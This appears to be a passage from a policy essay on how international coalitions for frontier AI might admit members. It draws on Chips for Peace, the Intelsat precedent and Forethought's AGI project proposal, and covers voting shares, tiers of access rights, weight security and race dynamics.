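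The partnership would itself depend on an outsider, because it would have to buy American chips. US export rules could therefore divide its members. One such rule, described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), sorted the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, countries such as China and Russia that were already barred from buying the chips, and a large middle group. It also covered the storage of advanced model weights. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May 2025. Under a similar rule, a partnership that included both close allies and countries from the middle group might be unable to treat them equally.

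### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes a coalition whose members would regulate their own frontier AI companies, share the benefits of AI and keep dangerous systems from outsiders. This coalition would be easier to join because its members would not have to build a model together. The United States and its allies would lead it, but most states that accepted all three commitments could join. A state that broke them could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and software.

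Poorer members could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help design the package from the start. He also warns that a member might take computing power and model weights and then leave the agreement. Cash is also hard to recover, but with computing power and weights a departing member could run the coalition's most dangerous model.

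O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. He thinks that if China built an independent chip industry, a coalition without China would be much weaker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests separating access to chips from membership of a joint project. States with certified regulation could import advanced chips, while the United States and its allies could train frontier models together. A country could then qualify for chips even if the allies did not trust it with their research.

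### How states joined Intelsat

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, is a useful precedent because its members built and owned a valuable technology together. The United States led in satellite technology and wanted a global system quickly, partly to win influence in developing countries. It negotiated first with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and let other countries join later.

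Intelsat's founding treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave outsiders an unusually secure right to join. Article XII let any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, accede on financial conditions set by Intelsat's governing committee. The treaty gave the committee no ground for refusal other than price, but it set no limit on the price, which weakened the right to join.

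Each Intelsat member's votes equalled its quota, which was its percentage share of the costs. A member needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for a seat on the committee, though smaller investors could combine their quotas to share one. Existing members' quotas shrank to make room for newcomers, whose initial quotas could total at most 17 per cent. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with just over 60 per cent of the votes, and this cap kept it above half.

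For important decisions, including the financial terms for new members, supporters needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member held. The United States could block any terms, but needed at least 12.5 points from its partners to pass its own. The partners initially held about 40 points in total, so they could block American terms only if opponents held more than about 27 of them. The European countries could do this together, but none could do it alone. Türkiye has kept Cyprus out of the Missile Technology Control Regime for years with a single veto. Under these rules, it could have done so only if it had been by far the largest investor.

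The United States accepted that its dominance would be temporary. The 1964 agreement required new negotiations and guaranteed that the permanent arrangements would be open to every member of the telecommunications agency. The permanent arrangements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, according to Forethought.

The permanent agreement, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), gave every country one vote in an assembly that considered general policy. Investment still determined most seats on the board that ran the system, but five or more small investors from one region could together claim a seat, however little they had invested. All users paid the same rate for the same type of service, so a small country could use the satellites on equal terms and have some say over policy without buying much of the system.

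The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, had even simpler entry terms. Article 22 of its agreement, published in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), let a government join by declaring that it shared the organisation's goals and accepted its obligations. Intersputnik still remained small, perhaps because it had less to offer.

Intelsat also gave members free access to its inventions and technical data, which would be much riskier for AI. A country that learned how to build a satellite still needed a rocket to launch it, and at first the United States was the only member with suitable rockets. Few countries can make advanced chips, which might similarly limit who could use AI training methods. A lack of chips would be less of an obstacle to using stolen weights, because running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one.

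### An Intelsat for artificial general intelligence

The research organisation Forethought adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it presents as work in progress. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other governments and large companies could later buy shares, but companies would have no vote.

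| Shareholders | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| Offered in stages to later members and companies | 23% |

A country would be in good standing if it had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Countries in good standing would receive part of the profits even if they did not join, and could pay to use models the project made available. Countries not in good standing would be cut off from AI-related trade.

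Under the plan, the project would need a two-thirds majority of votes to refuse an applicant that was willing to invest and follow the rules, whereas the OECD needs unanimity to admit one. But before any later members buy shares, the United States would hold 78 per cent of the founders' shares (52 of 67 points). If only those shares carried votes, it could refuse an applicant by itself. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree to major decisions. Its draft treaty omits this condition, although applicants would need it most in the project's early years.

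The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. If a thief had a 10 per cent chance of stealing each founder's part, the chance of stealing at least six would be about 1 in 16,000. If each founder had a full copy, the chance of stealing at least one would be 61 per cent. The project would still have to decrypt the weights to run the model, unless it could compute on them while they were encrypted. A thief would probably attack the data centre then, so splitting the weights does more to stop one founder from seizing the project than to stop a skilled spy.

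### Four rights that a tier can grant

Most of these plans bundle several rights into each tier. Petropoulos and colleagues, for example, would give full members both a vote and access to sensitive models. A coalition could admit more states if it granted the rights separately.

| Right | Can the coalition withdraw it? | What it could give away | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of finished models on the coalition's servers | Yes, immediately | Answers that help a rival train an imitation | Any state that accepts the safety rules |
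| Computing time on the coalition's machines | Yes, immediately | The means to train a rival model | Any such state, up to a limit |
| Research access | Only for future work | The methods behind the next model | Vetted people, project by project |
| A vote on deployment | Yes, if the charter allows it | Some of the founders' control | More states than have research access |

The coalition can offer the use of finished models most widely, provided that it keeps the weights, because users can send questions and receive answers without holding a copy. This still carries some risk, since a rival could collect millions of answers and train its own model to imitate them. The coalition could limit each user's questions and watch for this, though it probably wouldn't catch every attempt. Licensing the weights is much riskier because the coalition can end the licence but can't be sure that the user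 has deleted its copy.

Computing time is also fairly safe to share if the machines stay under the coalition's control. Forethought would require permission for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for H100 chips, 100,000 of them would reach that limit in about 117 days, while 10,000 would take more than three years. A country could use 10,000 chips for a year and stay below a third of the limit. That would allow a great deal of useful research, and the coalition could stop a suspicious job, which it could not do if it had sold the country the chips.

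Research access is the hardest right to share. A scientist who studies why models make mistakes may need only an older model, but one who helps design the next training run learns how to repeat it. That knowledge also makes other rights more dangerous to grant, because a government with the training method and a large allowance of computing time has most of what it needs to build a competing model. A coalition that shares computing time widely should therefore be strict about who learns its methods.

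A government could vote on deployment without access to model weights or training methods. Before deciding whether to release a medical model, for example, it would need to know how often the model gave harmful advice and whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Testers could report this without explaining how the model was trained. The founders may resist because they would lose some control, but that objection is separate from the risk of a leak.

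The charter would have to keep this vote separate from any decision to release the weights. Suppose nine founders hold the secrets and twenty other states have a vote but no research access. Under a two-thirds rule with one vote each, the twenty would have 69 per cent of the votes, enough to publish the weights over the founders' objections. Requiring approval from two thirds of each group would prevent this. The newcomers could then stop a reckless deployment but not force the founders to give up their secrets.

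### Whether tiers would entrench dependence

A country that can only use models on someone else's servers remains dependent on the owner. Abecassis and colleagues make this argument against buying American or Chinese AI, because the supplier could copy sensitive data, raise prices or cut off access. A research partner without a vote in the partnership they propose could face the same risks. Forethought concedes that its small group of founders would be "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

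The defence of a small coalition is that it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country. Abecassis and colleagues add that withholding a technology would be harder for several governments with different interests, which would have to agree, than for one government. That is plausible when the members disagree about the country that would be denied the technology. It is less reassuring for a country that they all distrust, or for any country if one member has 52 per cent of the votes.

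Enforceable terms would protect lower-tier members better than differences among the founders would. The coalition could promise equal prices for equal use, as Intelsat did, and a year's notice before ending access, except in an emergency confirmed by an independent panel. It could also set a date for renegotiating voting shares. Forethought proposes permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's partners waited nine years for permanent arrangements, but they could expect to gain bargaining power as their own technology caught up. If AGI made the founders much more powerful, they might have little reason to keep a promise to renegotiate.

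### Whether a joint project would speed up a race

Governments that pool their money and computing power could reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and rivals might hurry to keep up. Forethought accepts the first part of this objection. It expects its project to accelerate development by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It considers this worthwhile because the project would have a large enough lead to pause for a few months when the work became dangerous. Members would also give up their own frontier training, leaving fewer competitors.

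This reply depends heavily on who joins. If the American companies worked within one project and China stayed out, the race between the two countries would continue, possibly with more money on the American side. Forethought would encourage China to join and offer benefits to outsiders that refrained from large training runs. China would have good reason to decline, since the United States could decide most questions alone. It also might not trust a project controlled by its main rival to deliver the promised benefits.

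The problem with a partnership of bridge powers is that it would add a competitor without removing the United States or China. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership could focus on reliability instead of matching the largest companies' spending, and that its example might push others to behave more responsibly as they competed for the same researchers. But they also list stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members, and that prospect could make the superpowers less willing to slow down. Members could make their intentions more credible by agreeing in advance to pause large training runs if the United States and China accepted a verified limit, and by letting the inspectors who check that limit into their own data centres.
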